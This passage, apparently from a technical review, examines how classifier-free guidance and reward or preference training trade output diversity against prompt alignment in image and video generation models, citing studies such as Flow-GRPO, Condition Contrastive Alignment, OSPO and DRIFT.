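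As with other rewards, entropy can rise at first if guidance favours something that the unguided model usually omits. Suppose snow appears in 30% of unguided images for a prompt about snow, and in 10% of images in general. For that prompt, the entropy of whether an image contains snow is 0.88 bits without guidance, 0.96 bits with s = 1 and 0.57 bits with s = 2.

### The price of alignment

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, measured the benefit and the drawback of guidance, both in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The benefit is how much guidance raises the average of log[p(y|x)/p(y)] compared with ordinary sampling, and the drawback is the KL divergence from the ordinary conditional distribution.

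At any given divergence, the tilted distribution is the only one that achieves the largest possible gain. These largest gains form a frontier, along which a small increase in gain adds about s times as much divergence, where s is the guidance scale. The added divergence is therefore small near s = 0, about equal to the added gain at s = 1, and about five times the added gain at s = 5. The frontier also limits fine-tuned models, since the proof covers every distribution, however developers obtain it.

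Metzer and colleagues' diversity index is e^(−V), where V is the KL divergence between the guided distribution and the model's distribution without a prompt. A prompt that simply picked out 1% of everything the model can generate would have an index of 0.01. Guidance increases V by the gain plus the cost, so better alignment always reduces the index.

The index depends on more than output entropy. If the distribution without a prompt is the average over all prompts, then the average of V across prompts is the mutual information plus the divergence between the pooled outputs and that distribution. The index can therefore fall because outputs have become more specific to their prompts, or because outputs for all prompts have moved towards images the model would otherwise rarely produce.

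Even so, the index agreed fairly well with visible variety. Metzer and colleagues compared it with the Vendi score for DiT-XL/2, which generates images from ImageNet class labels. Across 100 classes, those that lost more on the index under guidance tended to lose more Vendi diversity, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. In 28 of 30 classes, the two measures ranked the guidance scales in the same order.

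On Stable Diffusion 1.5, V without guidance was 4.0 nats for "an animal", 6.0 for "a dog" and 11.3 for "a golden retriever". The differences between prompts roughly matched the shares of photographs in a large public collection that fitted each description. Unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" gained more alignment for the same sacrifice than plain ones such as "a dog".

The loss of variety was easy to see in FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a more recent model. Without guidance, images for each prompt differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. At w = 6.25, a recommended setting, the pictures of a corgi in space all showed the dog riding a bicycle in the same pose in front of a galaxy, and differed only in the lighting and the bicycle. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing at w = 13. The same guidance scale can therefore remove much more variety from some prompts than from others.

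A high scale doesn't guarantee a recognisable image either. In one comparison with s = 6, guidance turned DiT-XL/2's picture of a hook almost entirely white.

### Why samplers miss the tilted distribution

At each noise level, the guided prediction is correct for a tilted distribution of noisy images. But to finish with the tilted distribution of clean images, a sampler would have to pass through noisy versions of that distribution, which differ from the distributions guidance uses. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference. The correct weight for a noisy image is the average of p(x|clean image)^w over the clean images it could have come from, whereas guidance averages p(x|clean image) first and then raises the result to the power w.

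Suppose w = 3 and two noisy images are equally likely. The first has an equal chance of becoming a very good match for the prompt, with p(x|clean image) = 0.9, or a very poor one, with p(x|clean image) = 0.1. The second can only become a middling match, with p(x|clean image) = 0.5. The average of the cubes is 0.365 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the first should be almost three times as likely. But guidance uses the cube of the average, which is 0.125 for both, so it gives them equal weight. It therefore gives too little weight to noisy images that could still become very good matches.

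*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews earlier proofs of the mismatch. In one, Bradley and Nakkiran showed that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produce different distributions under guidance, neither of which is the tilted one.

The gap can be large. For DiT-XL/2's zebra class at s = 2, Metzer and colleagues estimated that guided sampling used at least 10.1 nats, while a tilted distribution would have needed 3.9 for the same gain. At s = 4, the figures were at least 43 for guided sampling and 11 for the tilted distribution. They found a gap in all ten classes they examined at scales up to 2. These estimates assume that the network's predictions are exact, which is only approximately true.

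Better samplers can recover some of the difference. Adaptive projected guidance, which modifies the guidance direction, achieved about 20% to 30% more gain at the same divergence for three combinations of prompt and FLUX.2 model. On six DiT-XL/2 classes, the results ranged from 19% more gain to 15% less. Part of the divergence that guidance causes therefore comes from the sampler and is not needed to follow the prompt.

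The factor 1 + s is therefore exact for the tilted distribution but not for the images users receive. The measurements support the weaker conclusion that guidance makes real outputs less varied and more closely tied to their prompts.

### Condition Contrastive Alignment

Language models rarely use guidance and get much of their ability to follow instructions from fine-tuning. In *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning could replace guidance in image models too. They used LlamaGen and VAR, two families of models that generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Each prompt was one of 1,000 ImageNet class labels.

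Guidance in such models acts on the scores for the next token. For the same beginning of an image, it multiplies the input's effect on the next token's log-odds by exactly 1 + s. But the sampler renormalises the probabilities at every token, so whole images still do not follow the tilted distribution exactly.

Condition Contrastive Alignment starts from a classification problem. Mix images that have their own labels with images that have labels taken from other images, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The ideal classifier's log-odds for a correct pair are log[p(y|x)/p(y)], which is exactly the reward implicit in guidance. Chen and colleagues express these log-odds through the image model itself, as β log[p_θ(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)], where p_θ is the model in training and β = 1/s. If the classification is ideal, p_θ must then be the guided distribution.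 The loss for an image y with its own label x and another image's label x′ is

−log σ(β log[p_θ(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)]) − λ log σ(−β log[p_θ(y|x′)/p_ref(y|x′)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reducing the first term makes the image more probable under its own label, and reducing the second makes it less probable under the wrong one. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The method needs no human judgements and no data beyond the original training set.

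One pass through that set, about 1% of the original training, brought the models close to guided quality at half the sampling cost:

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Inception score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-3B, no guidance | 9.38 | 112.9 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-3B, contrastive training | 2.69 | 276.8 | 0.59 |
| LlamaGen-3B, guidance | 2.18 | 263.3 | not reported |
| VAR-d30, no guidance | 5.25 | 175.6 | 0.62 |
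| VAR-d30, contrastive training | 2.54 | 264.2 | 0.56 |
| VAR-d30, guidance | 1.92 | 323.1 | not reported |

FID measures the distance between generated and real images in the features of an image-recognition network. Recall is the share of real images that resemble at least one generated image, so a fall indicates lost variety. The logarithm of the Inception score estimates the mutual information between an image and the class a classifier assigns to it. For LlamaGen-3B, this estimate rose from 6.8 to 8.1 bits, while recall fell.

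This is the expected combination of less variety and more dependence on the prompt, though both measures are indirect. Recall measures variety across all classes together, and the Inception score does not measure whether the recognised class is the one requested.

The link to guidance explains why the method works, but it doesn't predict how strongly a given setting will act. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.02, which corresponds to a guidance scale of 50, but they used s = 3 when they compared sample images with guidance. They found that changing β had weaker and less predictable effects than changing λ, so they adjusted λ to trade variety against quality.

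DPO gave much worse results on the same matched and mismatched pairs. On the smaller LlamaGen-L, recall fell from 0.67 to 0.40, and FID worsened from 19.0 to 61.7. On VAR-d24, DPO raised the Inception score from 154 to 233 but cut recall from 0.62 to 0.34, whereas contrastive training reached a score of 299 with a recall of 0.55. DPO acts only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and Chen and colleagues found that the probability of correct pairs kept falling during training. How much variety the model loses therefore depends on the loss function as well as on the contrast between prompts in the data.

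### Guidance as policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions in each state, and an action's advantage is how much more future reward it brings than the policy's average. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that reweighting a policy by any bounded, non-negative function that never decreases with the advantage cannot lower the policy's expected total reward. The paper's method, CFGRL, uses guidance to do the reweighting.

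Reweighting by f cannot lower the average advantage in any state, because f never decreases as the advantage grows. That average is zero under the original policy, so it is at least zero in every state under the new one. By a standard theorem, total reward therefore does not fall.

CFGRL trains one network to imitate recorded actions, both with and without a label that marks good actions. Guidance with weight w targets the original policy multiplied by f^w, where f is a function of the action's advantage. If f = exp(advantage) and w = 1/β, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. Developers can therefore adjust the strength of optimisation by changing w, without retraining the model.

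In one set of simulated tasks, the label was a goal that the robot had to reach. Raising w from 1 (ordinary goal-conditioned imitation) to 3 increased the success rate from 4% to 30% in a very large maze and from 13% to 37% in a task with a cube and camera images. In a maze with teleports, the success rate fell from 46% to 41%. The theorem compares each guided policy with imitation that has no goal, so it does not guarantee that w = 3 will beat w = 1.

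Frans and colleagues note that the theory assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the reweighted policy. One of their experiments shows that the second assumption matters. They labelled an action good if its advantage was zero or more, so f was always 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power does not change it, so every positive w should have given the same result, yet varying w could still improve performance.

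Guidance also depends on how strongly the model already responds to its input, because it multiplies that response by 1 + s, and a response of zero stays zero. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that this response was very weak in policies they trained to produce actions with a requested advantage. Across 20 simulated tasks, moving the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as drawing new random noise did.

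Zhou and Levine also showed that when the label is a number, ordinary guidance favours actions whose advantage is close to the requested value and penalises better ones. They instead add the difference between the network's predictions for a high request and a low one. If the label equals the advantage plus Gaussian noise, the quadratic terms cancel and leave a reward proportional to the advantage. After changes to training made the network respond to the request, varying the request changed the actions more than the noise did.

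### Preference pairs from altered prompts

Other methods bring a contrast between prompts into preference training itself. A common way to make preference pairs automatically is to generate several images for one prompt and pair the best with the worst. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,000 such pairs from the image and language model Janus-Pro-7B. In every category of prompt, some pairs contained two images that got exactly the same details right and wrong, so those pairs provide no information about how well an image follows its prompt.

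OSPO generates the rejected image from an altered prompt. Janus-Pro writes a prompt, then makes a second version by replacing, swapping or dropping an object or attribute. It adds the same background detail to both versions and generates an image from each. It then answers yes-or-no questions about the images, and OSPO uses the answers to discard pairs in which the preferred image matches the original prompt poorly or the rejected image matches it on every point. Training raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, with extra weight on the parts that show the objects, and also teaches the model to imitate the preferred image.

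The gains were large on T2I-CompBench++, a test of prompts that combine several objects and attributes. The 7B model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.86 for colour and from 0.17 to 0.36 for positions in the image plane, compared with 0.74 and 0.21 after training on best-versus-worst pairs. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the requested objects, the overall score rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, and the position score from 0.78 to 0.83. On DPGBench, which uses long prompts, the overall score rose from 83.8 to 85.6, but the relations score fell from 92.7 to 89.5.

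Most of the improvement seems to come from the pairs. Without the added detail, the filtering or the selection of the best pair, the average score for colour, shape and texture still rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Adding only the detail raised it to 0.72, and the full method reached 0.76. Giving extra weight to the objects made almost no difference to this score. Oh and colleagues generated the training images with guidance, so some of the gain may come from imitating guided images. The three benchmarks measure agreement with the prompt, not within-prompt diversity.

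The loss evaluates both images under the original prompt, so it trains the log-odds between them for that prompt only. Input sensitivity depends on how those log-odds change under the altered prompt. A model could reduce the loss by making the rejected image less likely under every prompt. This should matter less if the training set contains both versions of a contrast, such as "left of" in one original prompt and "right of" in another.

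Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, gave each image in a pair its own caption. They started from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Their loss has the form of DPO, but the two log-probability ratios use different captions:

−log σ(β log[p_θ(y₁|z₁)/p_ref(y₁|z₁)] − β log[p_θ(y₂|z₂)/p_ref(y₂|z₂)])

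The preferred image is y₁ and the rejected one is y₂, with captions z₁ and z₂. In one version, a captioning model writes both captions. If z₂ describes y₂ accurately, training makes y₂ less likely under a prompt that fits it, which is the opposite of what guidance does. A hybrid version first distorts z₂ with a paraphrasing model, so z₂ matches y₂ less closely and the loss is closer to Condition Contrastive Alignment. The hybrid also did better overall, with a GenEval score of 0.510, compared with 0.497 for the first version and 0.478 for the original model, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

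The scores by category are more informative. Diffusion-DPO is DPO adapted to diffusion models, and here it used the original Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Model | Counting | Colours | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Imitation of preferred images | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
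| Two captions, hybrid | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The hybrid was much better than the original model at counting, but no better at placing objects or giving each object the right attribute. These two tasks depend most on how the words of the prompt are combined. A paraphrasing model may reword a caption without producing the precise contrasts, such as left versus right, that OSPO's swaps can create.

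### Whether people's preferences contrast prompts

Each comparison in Pick-a-Pic has one prompt and two images, so it provides information about the reward gap between the two images for that prompt only. Input sensitivity depends on how that gap changes under another prompt, which a reward model has to infer from many different pairs. If people choose the red car when the prompt asks for red and the blue car when it asks for blue, the reward model can learn that the colour in the prompt matters. Pairs in which both images have the right colour can teach it only about other qualities, such as sharpness, that people may prefer whatever the prompt.

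In Pick-a-Pic, preferred images seem to match their prompts only slightly better than rejected ones. Saeidi and colleagues scored the images with CLIPScore, which uses a neural network to rate how well an image matches a text. Preferred images averaged only 1.3 points higher than rejected ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. When each image had its own machine-written caption, the difference was up to 4.3 points. But CLIPScore can miss errors in word order and position, so a small average difference does not prove that people ignored the prompt.

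With Diffusion-DPO, counting improved by 11 percentage points and colours by 3, while position, attribute binding and scenes with two objects became slightly worse. These small declines are weak evidence of harm, because the position score started at only 9% and all the results come from one older model. The results do show that preference training can make a model follow some parts of its prompts better without improving others. Imitating the preferred images alone raised counting by 7 points, so much of the 11-point gain may not depend on comparisons with rejected images.

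## An image model trained with rewards: Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO, the method behind the dog and tie example, trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce images that match their prompts. Its best-studied version uses the object-detector reward, which depends strongly on the prompt. If the theory of tilted distributions applies, images for one prompt should become more alike and respond more to the words the detector checks. The detector does not check background or style, so the theory doesn't predict that these will follow the prompt more closely.

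### How Flow-GRPO samples, scores and updates

In the released configuration, each training round covers 48 prompts, and the model generates a group of 24 images for each. It takes 10 denoising steps per image during training, which saves time, and 40 in normal use. Liu and colleagues treat every step as a random choice. The network computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds noise of a set size:

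next image = mean(current image, prompt, t) + σ × noise

Because of the added noise, the next image follows a bell curve around the mean, and the algorithm can calculate how probable each step was. Without the noise, only one next image would be possible, so the algorithm would have no probability to raise or lower.

The detector then scores the finished images, with partial credit for partial success. For "a dog right of a tie", an image earns 1 if it shows one dog and one tie in the requested arrangement, 0.75 if it shows both in another arrangement, and a third if one of them is missing or doubled. GRPO makes the steps that led to above-average images in the group more probable, and the others less so. The KL penalty has a simple form because both models add the same amount of noise:

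KL for one step = (distance between the two means)² / (2σ²)

The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the trained network's prediction and the original's.

Training changes only the means, while σ and the starting noise stay fixed. Zhang and Liu note that a flow model therefore cannot widen its search when every image for a prompt fails. It can still lose variety, though. In one dimension, we could write the output as

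y = m(x) + c(x)z

where x is the prompt and z is noise with a fixed distribution. Halving c removes 1 bit of output entropy, although z is as random as before. Input sensitivity depends on how m and c change with the prompt. Training can alter both functions, and nothing in the sampler forces m to respond more to the prompt when c shrinks. Any connection between the two effects has to come from the reward or from the way the network learns.

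Zhang and Liu suggest that c shrinks because the network is smooth, so an update that favours the path from one noise sample to a good image also bends the paths of similar noise samples towards that image.

### Accuracy and variety on 553 prompts

Zhang and Liu tested both models on the 553 prompts of the GenEval benchmark, none of which are in the training set. They generated 32 images per prompt with each model. Both models used the same 32 samples of starting noise, number of steps and strength of classifier-free guidance, so differences in noise or guidance cannot explain the results. An image counted as correct only if the detector found exactly the requested number of each object and every other condition held. Under this rule, accuracy rose from 51% to 91%. Under GenEval's official rule, which allows surplus objects, it rose from 64% to 94%, close to the 63% and 95% that Liu and colleagues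 had reported.

Images can be wrong in many ways, so making fewer mistakes might explain part of the fall in within-prompt diversity from 0.36 to 0.24. To check, Zhang and Liu compared only correct images, using the 127 prompts for which both models produced at least three correct images out of eight. Diversity still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the correct images themselves had become more alike. For spatial relations, the comparison covers only seven prompts, because the original model rarely produced three correct images.

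The average accuracy combines two kinds of improvement, which Zhang and Liu separated with a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k images for a prompt is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 4 correct images out of 32, for example, pass@1 is 13% and pass@8 is 70%.

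| Skill | Correct images, before and after | pass@32, before and after | Original images needed to match one trained image | Within-prompt diversity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84%, 98% | 1.00, 1.00 | 4 | 0.30, 0.23 |
| Two objects | 50%, 95% | 0.99, 0.99 | 10 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| Counting | 55%, 94% | 0.99, 1.00 | 8 | 0.31, 0.20 |
| Colours | 71%, 89% | 0.96, 0.97 | 5 | 0.31, 0.24 |
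| Colours of two objects | 37%, 79% | 0.90, 0.98 | 8 | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Spatial relations | 16%, 94% | 0.69, 1.00 | more than 128 | 0.39, 0.22 |

The diversity figures come from a subset of 200 prompts with eight images each.

### Sharpened and unlocked skills

Zhang and Liu call a skill sharpened if training makes correct images more frequent but hardly raises pass@32. The first four skills in the table fit this definition. The original model could already produce a correct image within 32 attempts for 347 of the 353 prompts that test these skills. Without any training, a user could recover 90% of the total gain on the five skills other than relations by generating eight images with the original model and keeping the one that the detector scored highest.

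Sharpening alone can both lower output entropy and raise input sensitivity. For example, correct images for "three dogs" differ from correct images for "four dogs", so as the model puts more probability on correct images for each prompt, the two distributions become narrower and more different from each other.

Spatial relations improved in a different way, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. For 31 of the 100 relation prompts, the original model produced no correct image in 32 attempts, but the trained model succeeded on those prompts 93% of the time. Selecting the best of eight images from the original model recovers only 41% of the gain. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original model solved 89% of relation prompts, while the trained model succeeded 94% of the time with a single image.

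The original model may have given the images described as "unlocked" a small probability rather than none. A prompt with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 2%, and strong optimisation can make a rare output common. If training multiplied the odds of a correct image by 500, a success rate of 1% would become 83%, but a rate of 0.1% would become only 33%. If the multiplier were the same for every prompt, the final rate would therefore depend on the starting rate. For relations, it barely did. Prompts with no successes among the original 32 images ended at 93%, and those with 9 to 16 successes ended at 95%. On the other skills, the corresponding figures were 31% and 93%.

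According to Zhang and Liu, relations improved so evenly because the failures had a common cause. The original model often drew both objects but placed them with little regard for the relation word. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, 79% of groups of 24 images would contain no correct arrangement, so the model could learn from those groups to draw both objects but not where to put them. But the same network handles every prompt, so successes on easier prompts could correct the placement on harder ones. Relation prompts also made up 41% of the training samples. This explanation fits the data, though Zhang and Liu did not measure whether updates for different relation prompts change the network in the same direction.

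They did test how far the improvement extends to new objects. In a smaller training run of their own, they used only relation prompts and left out 20 of the 80 kinds of object. After 95,000 images, accuracy had risen from 17% to 54% on prompts whose objects both appeared in training, and from 17% to 42% on prompts whose objects were both left out. Whether the exact prompt had appeared in training made no measurable difference. The model had therefore learned something about relation words that carried over to new objects, but it followed those words more reliably with objects from training. The 12-point gap comes from a single run, so its size is uncertain.

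### How strongly the relation word controls the layout

For images that contain both objects, we can estimate how much information the layout carries about the relation word. If "left of" and "right of" are equally likely, a layout that always follows the word carries 1 bit. The trained model's success rates of 100% and 96% for the two words imply at least 0.88 bits. The original model succeeded 21% of the time with either word. Its layouts carried at most 0.21 bits, assuming that it drew the opposite arrangement no more often than the requested one and that its other layouts did not depend on the word. Sensitivity to this relevant change therefore rose sharply, while within-prompt diversity fell.

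Other relation prompts followed the same pattern as the dog and tie. For "a book above a laptop", the original model drew a book lying on the laptop and often hiding it, while the trained model used one standard layout with the two objects apart. The trained model draws one of a few such layouts, depending on the relation word.

Zhang and Liu also tested a version of the model that Liu and colleagues had trained to draw lettering. On 200 prompts that each asked for a quoted text, the share of images with exactly the right text rose from 19% to 64%. A model that ignored the prompt would almost never produce the right text, so this is also good evidence of greater sensitivity. Zhang and Liu reported within-prompt diversity only for the GenEval model, so this result does not show whether the lettering model also became less varied.

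The "left of" and "right of" prompts name different pairs of objects, so the results show that the layout follows the relation word across prompts, but not what else changes with that word. Replacing "left" with "right" in the same prompt might also change the breed of the dog or the colour of the tie. This would be easy to test directly by changing the word while keeping the starting noise fixed.

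### The same request in other words

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording prompts affects image models' scores. They had a language model rewrite the GenEval prompts and compared the scores before and after. The image models were Stable Diffusion 3, a Flow-GRPO model and a model trained with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning method.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
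|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Rewriting the prompts helped the untrained model and harmed both trained ones. The Flow-GRPO model's lead over Stable Diffusion 3 was 0.34 with the original wording and 0.18 with the new wording, so about half of its advantage depended on how the prompts were phrased. For lettering, the lead fell less, from 0.41 to 0.33.

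Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained models had memorised superficial features of the training prompts. This is plausible for Flow-GRPO, whose GenEval prompts come from a few fixed templates. But the trained models still did much better than Stable Diffusion 3 on rewritten prompts, so they had learned more than the templates. The rewriting was also a form of prompt enhancement, which usually adds detail, so it did not test only irrelevant changes. Rewriting may also have altered as many of the untrained model's images as of the trained models', with improvements and errors partly cancelling out in the untrained model's average.

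Their own method trains the image model and a prompt-rewriting language model together. Of the eight images in each training group, two use the original prompt and six use rewritten versions. With this method, the image model FLUX.1-dev scored 0.94 on the original prompts and 0.97 with rewriting. Reward training therefore does not have to make a model dependent on exact wording. However, the rewritten prompts in this test came from the same language model that took part in the training, so the image model may still be sensitive to rewording by ordinary users.

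### Training without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues also released a GenEval model trained without a KL penalty. Its strict accuracy was 92%, close to the 91% of the model trained with the penalty. But Zhang and Liu found that the two models' success rates differed by more than 10 percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts. The model without the penalty did better on 62 and worse on 55.

| Prompt | Correct images out of 32: original model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without KL penalty |
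|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |

The original model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear. The model trained with the penalty still drew toys, but the model trained without it switched to an animal. A toy is a reasonable answer to the prompt, so this change shows a closer fit to the detector's classifications more than a better response to the user. The conflict between the detector and the prompt is even clearer for "a brown orange", which the model trained without the penalty drew as a dried slice.

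Without the penalty, every image also had the same pale background, both within and between prompts, and different noise samples produced nearly identical compositions. The objects and their positions still followed the prompt on most requests. A model can thus become more sensitive to the prompt in one aspect of its images and less sensitive in another. The reward does not directly score backgrounds, but plain ones may make objects easier to detect. If so, the model would get a higher reward for them whatever the prompt, as with the prompt-blind rewards in the theory.

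When Liu and colleagues trained the model with PickScore and no KL penalty, the quality of single images did not decline, but visual diversity collapsed. With the penalty, the model could reach a similar reward after longer training and keep more variety. Liu and colleagues concluded that Flow-GRPO reduces diversity very little. The fall of a third on GenEval casts doubt on that conclusion, since Zhang and Liu measured it on a model trained with the penalty. The four automatic quality scores that Liu and colleagues used rate one image at a time, so they don't measure how alike the images for a prompt have become.

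### Rewards for looks alone

The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt, so it provides a test of rewards that don't depend on the prompt. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, used it to train the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods.

One of these, DRaFT, calculates how small changes to the network would affect the aesthetic score and adjusts the network to raise it. As the score rose, the images gradually lost their subjects and became abstract textures, which Kang and colleagues call semantic collapse. Their backgrounds and textures also converged on similar patterns, which they call diversity collapse. Flow-GRPO's detector reward prevents this kind of semantic collapse, because an image without the requested objects receives little reward.

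Collapse also depended on how training reached a given score. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic predictor. They used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, to measure how well the images matched their prompts. They measured diversity as the average distance between images, calculated with a network called DreamSim.

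| Training method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO (bootstrap version) | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF (bootstrap version) | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF both use a KL penalty and reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SQDF's images matched their prompts far better and were more than twice as varied. SQDF, which Kang and colleagues developed, estimates the finished image at each denoising step and uses the reward for that estimate to adjust the network. It gives less weight to early steps, where the estimates are unreliable, and reuses earlier images in training. Without the lower weight on early steps, the aesthetic score eventually rose further, but diversity and the match to the prompt dropped substantially.

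These results fit the prediction that a prompt-blind reward can weaken the connection between prompt and output. They do not test the more precise prediction that log-odds sensitivity stays constant at the optimum, because no measure compares the probability of the same image under two prompts. SQDF's success shows that a prompt-blind reward does not necessarily destroy the connection at moderate strength.

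### Preference rewards and DRIFT

PickScore and HPSv2, another reward model trained on people's choices, score an image on both its appearance and its match to the prompt. Training with them tests preference optimisation more directly than training with the object detector or the aesthetic predictor. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used each of these two reward models to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. The Dirac delta in the title is a distribution with all its probability on a single output.

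Their remedy, DRIFT, changes GRPO in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which excludes images with unusually high or low rewards. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps that determine the overall composition. It also gives each image a limited bonus for differing from the others in its group. The results below are for training with PickScore, whose scores they rescaled from 0 to 1.

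| Model | Training | Reward | Diversity (DreamSim) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

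Preference training with plain GRPO cut both measures of diversity by 40% to 55%. Adding the KL penalty recovered only a small part of the lost diversity, possibly in part because the penalty acts only on images the model still generates. Once a kind of image has disappeared from the samples, there is no training signal to bring it back.

DRIFT achieved higher rewards than GRPO and kept more diversity, but less than the original models had. Measured by DreamSim, it recovered about half of the diversity lost under GRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about a third on 3.5 Medium. The Vendi score is a fairer test because DRIFT uses DreamSim distances during training, and by that score it recovered only about a fifth on either model.

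The diversity bonus in DRIFT can change which images score highest, and the method probably works for that reason. Liu and colleagues offer a proof in the DRIFT paper that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but by their own derivation, an image's total bonus depends on how much the finished image differs from the rest of its group. In their tests, too large a bonus slowed progress on the main reward.

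The prompt noise might also make the model less sensitive to small edits, because training rewards the model for producing good images from slightly altered versions of the prompt's representation. That would help with paraphrases but could hurt when a single word matters. Liu and colleagues found that noise during training increased diversity, while noise added only when the model was used had no noticeable effect. They did not compare outputs for edited prompts. A higher PickScore does not show whether sensitivity changed, because it can reflect better looks, a closer match to the prompt or both.

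Other studies suggest that the loss of variety is common but that some remedies do not harm prompt following. *APT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made four image models less varied, while generally improving how well they matched the subject and rendered text. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes DISCO, a diversity-focused training method for images of several people. DISCO raised the image model Flux-Dev's score on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, from 24.6 to 27.6, and its score for positions from 41.5 to 45.1. These scores measure agreement with the prompt, so by themselves they do not show that variety increased.

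### When distillation is the cause

Image models can also lose variety through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a slower teacher in far fewer denoising steps. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which used 40 steps, with a student that used four. Within-prompt diversity fell from 0.283 to 0.236, although the training objective contained no reward. Two preference scores were higher for the student, with average PickScore rising from 22.48 to 22.73 and HPS from 0.285 to 0.304.

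These numbers probably result partly from the student's training objective, KL(student ‖ teacher), which barely penalises the student for leaving out images that the teacher produces often. Someone who saw only the numbers might wrongly conclude that developers had trained the student on human preferences.

Tang and colleagues traced most of the loss of diversity to the first denoising step. In a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they replaced that step with the teacher's steps over the same interval and left the other three unchanged. Diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own 0.269. They then trained a small correction for the first step only. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it increased the student's diversity from 0.236 to 0.328, while PickScore fell by 1.5% and HPS by 2.8%.

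Zhang and Liu's comparison avoids this problem because both of their models start from the same weights and use the same number of steps. The problem remains in comparisons between separately developed models, such as the one in *PromptRL*. Wang and colleagues found that images for the same prompt had a similarity of 0.58 to 0.72 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 in FLUX.1-dev. They attribute the difference to a conflict between following prompts precisely and producing varied images, but any of the other differences in the models' design and training could also have reduced the variety.

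## Video models that lose motion under reward training

Preference optimisation often reduces the motion in a video model's clips. The clips can still be varied, because a model can produce many different slow clips for one prompt. The model can also remain as responsive to the prompt, if it still generates more motion for "a dog running" than for "a dog asleep".

### Why still clips win comparisons

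To collect preferences for DPO, developers usually generate two clips from the same prompt with different noise samples and ask people to choose one. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pair in which one clip is clean but nearly static, and the other has the requested motion but also distorted limbs or flicker. The models studied in the paper made slow clips well and fast ones badly, so people who chose the cleaner clip often chose the one with less motion. DPO uses only the choice, not the reason for it, so it makes still clips more likely. A reward model trained on such choices can pick up the same bias.

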